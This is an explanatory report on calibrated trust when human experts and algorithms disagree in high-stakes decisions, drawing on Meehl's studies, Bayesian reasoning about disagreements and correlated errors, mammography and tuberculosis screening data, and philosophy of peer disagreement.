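# When experts and algorithms disagree: calibrated trust in AI advice for high-stakes decisions

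## The problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

Experts in many professions now have a second opinion from software when they decide cases. A radiologist may have a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a judge may have a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Mostly the two opinions agree. When they differ, someone has to choose which to act on, usually with no way of knowing at the time which is right, and the wrong choice can harm a person's health or deprive them of their liberty. Psychologists, statisticians, philosophers and lawyers have all worked on this problem, which is much older than modern AI. The earliest known study comparing expert forecasts with a formula dates from 1928.

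Breast cancer screening is a current example. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference with a head radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for tests. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at 12 screening sites could choose to read with a program called Vara MG. When the program rates a scan as highly suspicious, the radiologist first reads it without help. If the radiologist marks the scan as normal, an alert outlines the suspicious region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert.

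Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, counted 2,233 such alerts among 260,739 women. (Bunk works for the company that makes the program.) The radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, a little under half, and the accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The opposite disagreement was more common but led to a cancer diagnosis much less often. In 8,032 cases, the program tagged the scan as normal but it went to a conference anyway, resulting in 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

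When a radiologist saw nothing and the program raised an alert, at least one woman in eleven had cancer, compared with one in 400 when a radiologist saw something and the program raised no alert. The second radiologist might have caught some of those tumours anyway, so the program didn't necessarily save all 204 women from a missed diagnosis. Nobody knows straight away how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because women who aren't recalled don't have a biopsy, and a tumour that both readers missed is found later, if at all.

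When an expert and an algorithm disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and either one's answer may become the final decision, so there are four possible outcomes. In this report, an override is a final decision that goes against the algorithm's recommendation.

| | The expert's view prevails | The algorithm's view prevails |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert was right** | Correct override | Over-reliance: the expert accepts wrong advice |
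| **The expert was wrong** | Under-reliance: the expert rejects correct advice | Correct reliance |

Most experimenters use these labels unchanged because they are easy to score once the true answer is known. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, also uses them but points out a flaw. Two loan applicants can have identical files and get identical recommendations, and then one defaults and the other repays. A loan officer who followed the advice both times reasoned the same way, yet the scoring counts one decision as a mistake. The German figures have the same problem. Of the 541 women recalled after an accepted alert, 337 turned out not to have cancer. Strict scoring would count all 337 recalls as over-reliance, although few people would want the radiologist to have done otherwise. Zhang describes an alternative from Fok and Weld, who would judge reliance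 by whether the algorithm could be expected to do better than the person on that decision. This is hard to measure in experiments, but it is the only standard the person deciding can use, because they don't yet know the outcome.

### Experts against formulas

The oldest way to find out whether experts or algorithms are more accurate is to have both predict the same cases and count how often each is right. In a 1928 study, the sociologist Burgess used the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees to tally how many of 21 factors counted for or against each one's success on parole. Prison psychiatrists also judged the prisoners. When two of the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the tally. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists left out doubtful cases, while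 the tally covered everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies of this sort in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction "clinical" if a person weighed the evidence in their head, and "statistical" if a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table, combined it. In passages reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counts 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict one is about including them, and reports that in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better.

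The experts often predicted less accurately despite having more information. In one of Meehl's studies, college counsellors forecast the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota, and a clerk forecast them with an equation that used only high-school rank and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of those numbers, plus further test scores, an eight-page personal record and an interview with each student. For the women, the two methods did about equally well, with predictions that correlated with actual grades at 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation. For the men, the equation did better, at 0.45 to the counsellors' 0.35, though Meehl in 1954 did not consider this gap statistically significant.

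Another study suggests that experts can recognize the factors that matter but fail to combine them well. Skilled readers of case files rated several fairly complex factors from first interviews, and a crude formula that combined their ratings predicted clients' progress with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample. The readers' own overall predictions from the same interviews were no better than chance.

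Meehl was more careful than some later enthusiasts. He noted that nearly all the studies predicted one of three things (success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis), and that little was known about how good the clinicians were. Further research mostly removed the worry about the narrow range of outcomes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour, found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) had already reported that, of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring one method only if the difference was about as large as 60% correct against 50%.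 The eight exceptions had no field or type of clinician in common, and experience made little or no difference.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to hand their caseload to a formula simple enough for a bright child to work out.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for hesitating to follow an algorithm. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and it gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going this Friday. Nobody would stick with 0.84 after learning that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. A broken-leg case is one in which the person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm does not take into account.

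Anyone who wants to overrule a formula can claim to have found a broken leg, and Grove and Meehl thought most such claims were bad. The hip cast is safe to act on because anyone can verify it by looking and everyone agrees that it rules out a trip to the cinema. A parole board's feeling that a prisoner has reformed meets neither condition. A radiologist who knows that the outlined spot is a scar from an earlier operation is close to Meehl's example, unlike one who merely finds the spot unimpressive.

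They also argued from arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and disagree on 200 of them. The formula gets 750 right and the expert 700. Their scores are identical on the 800 cases where they agree, so the gap of 50 comes entirely from the other 200, where the formula must have been right 125 times and the expert 75. In general, if they disagree on a share *d* of cases, and the expert is right in a share *h* of those, the expert's overall accuracy minus the formula's is *d*(2*h* − 1), which is negative whenever *h* is below one half. Since experts hardly ever beat formulas overall, experts must usually be wrong when they disagree with a formula.

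This is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, as Grove and Meehl went on to admit. Many disagreements, perhaps most, arise because the expert weighs the same facts badly or inconsistently, not because the expert claims to have spotted a broken leg. Suppose that 20 of the 200 disagreements involved a real broken leg and that the expert was right in 18 of those. The expert was then right in only 57 of the other 180, and those errors outweigh the good overrides in any overall score. Yet a policy of following the formula except in those 20 cases would get 766 right, better than either alone. If someone talked the expert out of just those 20 overrides, the expert's total would drop from 700 to 684.

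For that situation, they advised teaching experts that the equation generally does better and letting them override it only when the exception is clear-cut. Whether experts can tell a clear-cut exception from a hunch was an open question in 1996, when they wrote that "we are unaware of even a single study that addresses it".

So the record of averages left something out, but averages do bear on the single case. Grove and Meehl defended this point against the common complaint that statistics concern groups, while the patient in the room is an individual. They described two revolvers, one with a single live round in its six chambers and the other with five. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette just once still has every reason to care which gun it is.

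Which average to use is still an open question. They noted that Meehl's chance of dying within the year was one number for a white man of 75, higher given his damaged heart valve, and lower again given that he walked five miles a day and had quit smoking. Each number is a correct frequency for its group. An expert who knows something the formula lacks can place the case in a narrower group than the formula can, and the formula's average track record is weak evidence of how well it predicts in that group.

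*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) argues that statistical prediction beats human judgment almost by definition because of how researchers compared the two. Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and facts that a machine can read, and predictions are scored by how many are correct on average. For example, if 70% of people with a certain record succeed on parole, "success" is the best guess for every one of them. A judge who works from that record alone and sometimes guesses "failure" will score lower on average, so the judge needs a fact that is not in the record to beat the rule.

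Having more material is not the same as having such a fact, as the Minnesota counsellors found. Courts have the same difficulty. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that real judges work from police reports, victim impact statements and unstructured clinical assessments, which are much noisier than the inputs people get in laboratory comparisons with risk scores. There may be a real broken leg among the many details in this material that only look like one.

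### Trust, reliance and accuracy

If an algorithm should be believed in some cases but not in others, trusting or distrusting it across the board will lead to mistakes. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave the standard account of what to aim for instead. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help one reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and one stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the source provides. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or may use it under a heavy workload without trusting it much.

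Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to what Lee and See call misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system failed and the crew did not step in. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also rise and fall with the system's ability. Lee and See call this resolution. It should also be specific to particular functions of the system. A radiologist with the same middling confidence in everything Vara MG produces might have the right amount of trust on average but the wrong amount in both its alerts and its all-clears.

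The German radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts. That figure measures their reliance on the program, and their trust can't be inferred from it. Reliance also comes in degrees. The radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the program had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on scans without a tag and 99 seconds on scans with an alert. Part of that difference may be because normal-looking scans are quicker to read. But a radiologist who hurries because of a tag is relying on it, even without clicking "accept".

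"Calibration" also has a second meaning, which applies to probabilities. A program is calibrated in this sense if, of 100 scans it gives an 80% chance of cancer, about 80 turn out to show cancer. This property is useful but weak. About 6 in every 1,000 women in the German study had cancer, so a program that gave every woman a probability of 0.6% would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help identify which women had cancer.

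Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. Suppose a doctor alone gets 80 of 100 cases right and a program alone gets 85. If the doctor gets 88 right with the program's help, they complement each other. If the doctor gets only 83 right, the program has helped the doctor, but patients would have been better off with the program alone. Human-AI teams often get this second kind of result. There was already a hint of this in Meehl's book, where fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students. Even when they knew an equation's prediction beforehand, they tended to do worse than the equation, though the difference was only of borderline significance.

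Diagnostic accuracy requires at least two numbers, rather than the single one used in these examples. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography software with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1% against the reader's 43.7%, so it caught about ten more cancers among every 100 women who had the disease. Both sensitivities look low partly because the follow-up ran for 39 months and included cancers that surfaced after the screening. The software's specificity was 94.3% against the reader's 95.2%, so it raised about nine more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer.

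Neither pair of numbers is simply better than the other. A reader who flagged more scans would catch more cancers and raise more false alarms without becoming more skilled. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that doctors and diagnostic formulas probably differ because they require different amounts of evidence before calling a case positive. Whether to prefer the doctor or the formula for a given disease then depends on how much good a correct diagnosis does and how much harm a false one causes.

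## Calculating what a disagreement shows and which error to risk

Suppose an algorithm flags a patient as having a disease, and a clinician who judged the case separately thinks the patient is healthy. If both track records are known, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the patient has the disease. The decision to treat also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

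### Combining two conflicting judgements

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. The clinician's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, and the algorithm's are both 90%. Assume for now that their errors are independent given the patient's true state. This means that if a patient has the disease, the algorithm is equally likely to miss it whether or not the clinician does, and if a patient is healthy, the algorithm is equally likely to raise a false alarm whether or not the clinician does.

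Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The algorithm flags 90 of them, and the clinician misses a fifth of those 90, or 18. The algorithm also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, and the clinician correctly clears four-fifths of those, or 72. The clinician therefore clears 90 patients whom the algorithm flags, and 18 of them, or 20%, have the disease. The same steps give the other rows.

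| Algorithm | Clinician | With the disease | Healthy | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Positive | Negative | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Negative | Positive | 8 | 162 | 4.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 2 | 648 | 0.3% |

The calculation is quicker in odds. Before anyone judges the patient, the odds of disease are 1 to 9. A positive result from the algorithm is nine times as common among people with the disease as among healthy people (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by 9. A negative judgment from the clinician is a quarter as common among people with the disease (20% against 80%), so it divides the odds by 4. Together they give odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of disease. Statisticians call these multipliers, 9 and 1/4, likelihood ratios.

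The algorithm is more accurate than the clinician, but when it flags disease and the clinician does not, it is wrong four times out of five. This is because healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a correct one. The algorithm's positive result still outweighs the clinician's negative one, so together they raise the chance of disease from 10% to 20%.

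A disagreeing opinion also means something different from a missing one. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an algorithm that each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. That chance rises to 83% if the other also flags the patient, and falls to about 2% if the other looks and finds nothing.

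### Which error to risk

Let *p* be the chance of disease, *F* the harm of treating a healthy person and *M* the harm of failing to treat a sick one. Treating has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not treating has an expected harm of *pM*. Treating is therefore better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Pauker and Kassirer brought this threshold into medicine in 1975, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* recounts. At the threshold, a clinician with no further tests available would be indifferent between treating and not treating.

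The harm of a miss is only the extra harm from missing the disease, because a patient who gets treatment may still suffer. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example of a model that estimates cancer risk. An undetected cancer causes 95 units of harm, a detected and treated one causes 15, and an unnecessary intervention causes 5. The extra harm from a miss is 80, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

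In the running example, suppose a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. Treatment is then justified when the probability of disease is above 1/20, or 5%. Among the 90 patients whom only the algorithm flags, treating everyone causes 72 false alarms, while treating no one causes 18 misses, which are as harmful as 342 false alarms, so treating them is better. Among the 170 whom only the clinician flags, treating everyone causes 162 false alarms, while treating no one causes 8 misses, which are as harmful as 152 false alarms, so not treating them is slightly better. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and treatment is not justified for either group.

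Whom to believe and what to do are therefore separate questions. A clinician who treats because of the algorithm's lone positive can still think the patient is probably healthy, and will be right 80% of the time. Two clinicians who agree that the chance of disease is 20% can also choose differently, because one thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the other only twice as bad. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* makes the same distinction between the probability, which comes from Bayes' rule, and the decision, which also requires a value for how bad each combination of action and patient state is.

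That input is hard to estimate. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the threshold, which varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight clinicians and patients give to each harm. In the running example, one should act on the algorithm's lone positive if a miss is more than 4 times as harmful as a false alarm, and on the clinician's if it is more than about 20 times as harmful. Uncertainty about the ratio matters most near those two values. A clinician who is sure that the ratio is around 10 doesn't need a more exact figure, but one who can only place it between 15 and 25 doesn't know whether to act on their own lone positive.

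Chest X-rays from Yichang in China show that an algorithm's flag can be worth following up even when it is probably wrong. According to the counts in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, a program flagged 12,877 of 93,319 X-rays that radiologists did not. Only 159 of these, or 1.2%, came from people with tuberculosis, so a radiologist who dismissed any one of these flags would almost certainly have been right. Yet those 159 were more than half of the 273 tuberculosis cases in the set. Following up every such flag is worthwhile if missing a case is more than 80 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. That is plausible if the follow-up is a sputum test, and much less so if it is a long course of drugs.

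### When both make the same mistakes

The calculation so far has assumed that errors are independent, which is often unrealistic. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, the assumption is reasonable only if two tests rest on different biology, such as inspecting tissue by eye and detecting a pathogen's genes. A radiologist and a mammography program, however, read the same image. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where a program read first and a radiologist second, the radiologists missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the program had also missed. The radiologists were responding to the program's marks, which may explain some of this overlap.

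The overlap is only partial, though. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either a program or human readers had missed, but not both. The cancers missed by a program had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by humans.

Statisticians describe the overlap with a covariance, the amount by which two judges' shared results exceed what independence would produce. In the example, independent judges would both catch 72% of the people with the disease, and a covariance of 0.04 raises that to 76%. Since each judge's own sensitivity stays the same, the share only the algorithm catches falls from 18% to 14%, the share only the clinician catches falls from 8% to 4%, and the share both miss rises from 2% to 6%. The largest covariance here is 0.08, because the two can't both catch more than the clinician's 80%. *A Bayesian framework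 for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* treats the midpoint of the possible range, 0.04 here, as moderate dependence.

With a covariance of 0.04 among both the sick and the healthy, the table becomes:

| Algorithm | Clinician | With the disease | Healthy | Chance of disease | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 76 | 54 | 58% | 80% |
| Positive | Negative | 14 | 36 | 28% | 20% |
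| Negative | Positive | 4 | 126 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 6 | 684 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Two positives are now much weaker evidence of disease, because the same harmless feature may have caused both. The number of healthy people whom both the clinician and the algorithm flag triples from 18 to 54, while the number of sick people whom both flag barely changes. A positive from the algorithm alone is stronger evidence of disease than before. Healthy patients whom the algorithm flags now tend to be flagged by the clinician too, so a positive from the algorithm alone is less likely to be a false alarm. The algorithm's lone false alarms halve from 72 to 36, while its lone correct positives fall only from 18 to 14.

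The algorithm's sensitivity now depends on the clinician's verdict. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when results are positively dependent, the second test is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. Here, among patients whom the clinician clears, the algorithm catches 70% of disease cases instead of 90%, but it wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients instead of 10%, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 14 instead of 9. Among patients whom the clinician flags, it catches 95% of cases but wrongly flags 30% of healthy patients, so a positive result multiplies the odds by about 3.

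Correlated errors don't always make disease more likely after a lone positive. If the two judges shared only misses, and their false alarms were independent, the chance of disease after a positive from the algorithm alone would fall to 16%. If they shared only false alarms, it would rise to 33%. So one has to know which errors overlap as well as how much.

Correlated errors make disagreements rarer and easier to settle. In the example, disagreements fall from 260 to 180 per 1,000 patients, and the algorithm is right in 78% of them instead of 69%. But cases in which the clinician and the algorithm are both wrong, with no disagreement to alert anyone to the mistake, rise from 20 to 60. At the maximum covariance of 0.08, the algorithm would be right in every disagreement, so the clinician's judgment would add nothing to the algorithm's.

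The Yichang X-rays come close to that extreme. The program flagged all 70 people with tuberculosis whom the radiologists found. It also flagged 568 of the 609 healthy people whom the radiologists wrongly flagged. If their errors had been independent, that overlap would have been about 87. None of the 41 people flagged only by a radiologist had tuberculosis. Both the program and the radiologists missed 44 people who did have it.

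Wrongly assuming that the doctor and the algorithm make errors independently can do the most harm when a disease is rare. In Amin and colleagues' example, the 83% chance of disease after both flag a person depends on them almost never raising a false alarm about the same person. If they shared half of their false alarms, the chance would be only about 9%.

A second opinion is therefore worth more when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports figures from the breast screening trial ScreenTrustCAD that give this some support. Cancer was found in 2.5% of the women recalled for tests after both radiologists, but not the program, had flagged them, and in 25% of those recalled after one radiologist and the program had. Some of the difference arose because women flagged by both radiologists were more likely to be recalled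 after the consensus discussion that decided each case. But even as a share of all the women flagged, the cancers found after recall come to about 1.4% and 10%. The two radiologists may have been making the same mistakes, or the program may have been more accurate than either of them.

To find out how often the expert and the algorithm are wrong on the same case, someone has to record both judgements on each case before either has access to the other's. Separate studies of each can't show this overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals collect these paired judgements before they adopt a language model. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71%.

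Measuring this reliably takes many cases, because shared errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate that independence predicts, and withholding approval if the uncertainty range around the estimate includes that limit. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could check the true diagnosis in 20,000 cases, so most would have to do the Bayesian calculation with a rough guess at the covariance.

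### The cost of counting shared information twice

Judges can also overlap because they use the same information. A doctor who reads a blood test and then sees an algorithm's risk score may not realize that the score already includes the blood test. Amin and colleagues modelled what happens if the doctor treats the score as separate evidence, which experiments suggest radiologists do.

In their model, the doctor estimates a quantity, such as how severe an illness is. The doctor and the algorithm each average the clues they have from a pool of equally informative ones. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the algorithm's clues that the doctor already has. The doctor knows how accurate each average is but wrongly treats the two as independent.

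Suppose the doctor has ten clues and the algorithm has five, four of which the doctor already has, so λ is 0.8. Suppose also that the ten clues together are as informative as the doctor's background knowledge about such patients, and that background knowledge alone would give an average squared error of 1. By the model's formulas, the doctor working alone then has an error of 0.50. Using the algorithm's average perfectly would reduce this to 0.49, a small gain because the algorithm has only one new clue. Treating the average as independent evidence raises the error to 0.53, so the doctor does worse than without the algorithm, even though its information is sound and partly new.

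Amin and colleagues derive how much overlap is too much. If λ is below one half, the algorithm helps this doctor however weak it is. If λ is above one half, the algorithm helps only if its precision (the inverse of its error variance) is more than 2λ − 1 times the combined precision of the doctor's clues and background knowledge. In the example, at the same overlap, the algorithm would need more than twelve clues to help. Above a second limit, 0.75 in the example, the doctor with the algorithm never does better than the more accurate of the two alone, so it is best to use only that one.

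They also argue that λ stays about the same as algorithms improve, as long as new versions draw on the same pool of information. They conclude that the algorithm alone will eventually do best in every field. This conclusion holds only if doctors keep making this mistake. A doctor who combined the two averages correctly would do at least as well as either the doctor or the algorithm alone. Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real settings to future work, so we can't yet say whether it is above or below one half in radiology or any other field.

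### Why average performance misleads in a disagreement

Accuracy across all cases can differ from accuracy in disagreements, although people often settle a disagreement by asking who is right more often. In the example with independent errors, the algorithm is 90% accurate and the clinician 80%, but the algorithm is right in 69% of the 260 cases in which they disagree. That 69% is an average of two very different rates, 20% when the algorithm's result is positive and 95% when it is negative.

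Real data show a similar drop. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of human and AI judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, but in only about 62% of those where it disagreed with the person (it disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%). In Amoei and colleagues' example, the model is 92.5% accurate overall, but when only one of the model and the person is right, it is the model 57% of the time. Overall accuracy is higher because it includes the easy cases that both get right.

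A probability from the algorithm has a similar weakness to an accuracy figure, although it seems better suited to a single case. Of the 180 patients whom the algorithm flags in the independent example, 90 have the disease, so a calibrated algorithm could give all 180 a probability of 50%. That is right on average, but the chance is 80% for patients where the clinician agrees with the algorithm and 20% for those where the clinician disagrees.

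Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this is a general obstacle. They considered fixed rules that turn several parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, for example by averaging them or by following whoever is most confident. Unless a rule almost always follows the same party, it does worse than the *least* accurate party in some situations. The one safe exception is to defer to a party that is calibrated and completely certain. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it may be far from correct in the cases where the other party disagrees. Averaging may still work well in a particular clinic, but calibration alone can't guarantee this. One also needs independent errors or data on how the parties perform together.

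If the clinician's and algorithm's errors are independent, one can combine their judgments by multiplying the odds from the algorithm's probability by the clinician's likelihood ratio. In the example, 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and the clinician's negative divides them by 4, which again gives 20%. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, studied a general version of this method and proved that it becomes increasingly miscalibrated as the model approaches the best possible prediction. Suppose the algorithm's 50% already reflects everything the clinician looked at and is exactly right for patients like this one. The clinician's negative then adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 50%, but the formula gives 20%. A clinician who knows something the algorithm lacks, as in a broken-leg case, can still justify changing the number.

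### Why a person may not be able to use calibrated confidence

Clinicians rarely do such calculations. They compare the algorithm's confidence with their own and decide. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) considered sensible policies for deciding this way, meaning those under which a doctor who would treat a patient at given levels of confidence would also treat if either their own confidence or the algorithm's were higher. They proved that in some situations no such policy is the best one, even though the algorithm is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence is a good guide on average.

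Suppose the algorithm gives 200 patients a 50% chance of disease. The doctor moderately suspects disease in 100 of them and strongly suspects it in the other 100, but 80 of the moderate group and 20 of the strong group have it. The algorithm is calibrated, since 100 of the 200 have the disease. The doctor's suspicions can still be informative across all patients if they are more accurate at other levels of the algorithm's confidence. If the threshold for treatment is 50%, the best policy is to treat the patients the doctor suspects less and leave the others untreated, which no sensible doctor would discover. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez admit that their constructions are stylized, but one reversal like this is enough to make every sensible policy perform worse than the best one.

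They propose making the algorithm's confidence *aligned* with the person's, meaning that when both are higher, disease is never less likely. Calibrating the algorithm separately at each level of the person's confidence achieves this. In the example, it would show 80% for the moderate group and 20% for the strong group, and the doctor could follow the numbers. The doctor would have to state a confidence level first, so the number shown would depend on what the doctor already thinks.

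*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In three of the groups, the AI was equally well calibrated, but the researchers altered which cards players saw so that the players' own confidence fitted the AI's well or badly. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two groups with the better fit were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess than players in the third.

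Those groups differed in the cards they saw as well as in alignment, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as in the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's confidence recalibrated to fit the players' confidence. This removed about two-thirds of the average misalignment. The fourth group made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group, and the evidence for this was strong only for players whose first guess was already the best one. Misalignment therefore seems to be an obstacle, but correcting it has so far produced small gains, and only in a game that didn't involve experts.

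### When the patients change

All these figures are specific to one population. If the clinician and the algorithm in the running example move to a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, with the same error rates and errors that are still independent, the chance of disease when only the algorithm gives a positive result falls from 20% to about 2%. That is too low to act on if the threshold is 5%. If half of the patients have the disease, the chance is 69%.

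People's error rates can change with prevalence, which complicates an adjustment that would be easy if the rates stayed fixed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, in two settings. In the original screening programme, where cancer was rare, radiologists had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Radiologists who read the set without AI in the study had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. A positive reading multiplied the odds of cancer by about 39 in the screening programme but by only about 2.5 in the study. Differences between the readers may explain part of the gap. Researchers often include extra cancers in their test sets to save time, and a hospital that took its radiologists' error rates from such a study would give far too little weight to a radiologist's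 lone positive in ordinary screening.

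## Philosophical arguments for deferring, overruling or asking someone else

The calculations so far require error rates that a clinician facing a disagreement may not have. Philosophers start with less information, asking what someone should believe after finding that an equally competent person has studied the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates detailed work on disagreement to the 21st century, and most of it is about disagreements between people.

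### Disagreements between people

Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20% tip, and two of them work out different shares in their heads. If the two are equally good at arithmetic, neither seems entitled to assume that the other made the mistake. In *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) use this example, which comes from the philosopher David Christensen, to motivate the view that a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. On this equal-weight view, a doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis should move to 50% after learning that an equally good colleague puts it at 20%.

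In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends this view by asking what would happen if people could favour their own side. They would assume after each disagreement that the other person had probably made the mistake. After enough disagreements, they would conclude that they were the better judge, without ever having checked an answer. A radiologist who counts every conflict with a program as the program's error would come to distrust it for the same bad reason.

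A common objection to equal weight is that anyone who followed the rule would have few convictions left, because competent people disagree about almost every difficult question. Elga denies that this follows. A lack of conviction would matter less in a clinic, because a doctor who is only 50% sure can still decide by comparing the harms of the two possible errors.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects equal weight for a different reason, which is that it ignores the original evidence. Suppose a patient's file supports a 20% chance of disease, and two doctors misread it as supporting 60% and 80%. Splitting the difference would make 70% the reasonable conclusion, although nothing in the file supports it. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, is that the doctors should consider both the file and each other's opinions, so a doctor who read the file correctly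 should change their estimate less than one who misread it. Kelly may be right about what each doctor ought to believe, but a doctor who misreads a file usually believes they have read it correctly, so the view doesn't help the doctors find out which of them should give way.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when someone else is clearly the better judge, their opinion should replace one's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes a similar definition by Keren, in which an authority provides a "preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence". Grove and Meehl's arithmetic supports this up to a point, because an expert who is usually wrong when they disagree with a formula will lose accuracy by overruling it in a random selection of those cases.

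But someone who has set aside their own evidence can't notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. Elga would adopt his weather forecaster's confidence that it will snow tomorrow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He thinks complete deference is rarely justified, partly for this reason.

### What carries over to algorithms

Kelly (2006) counted people as peers only if they were equals in virtues such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and had seen the same evidence and arguments. An algorithm rarely has the same evidence as a doctor. It may have only the scan, while the doctor has also seen the patient. Honesty and thoroughness hardly apply to an algorithm, so we can compare only how often it and the doctor are wrong.

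An equal track record may be enough to justify giving an algorithm's judgement the same weight as an expert's. Kelly describes two people whose thermometers have been equally reliable in the past and now read 68 and 72 degrees. He opposes the equal-weight view, but even he finds it obvious that neither person should favour their own thermometer. A thermometer can't explain its reading, so an algorithm's inability to explain its output is no reason to ignore it.

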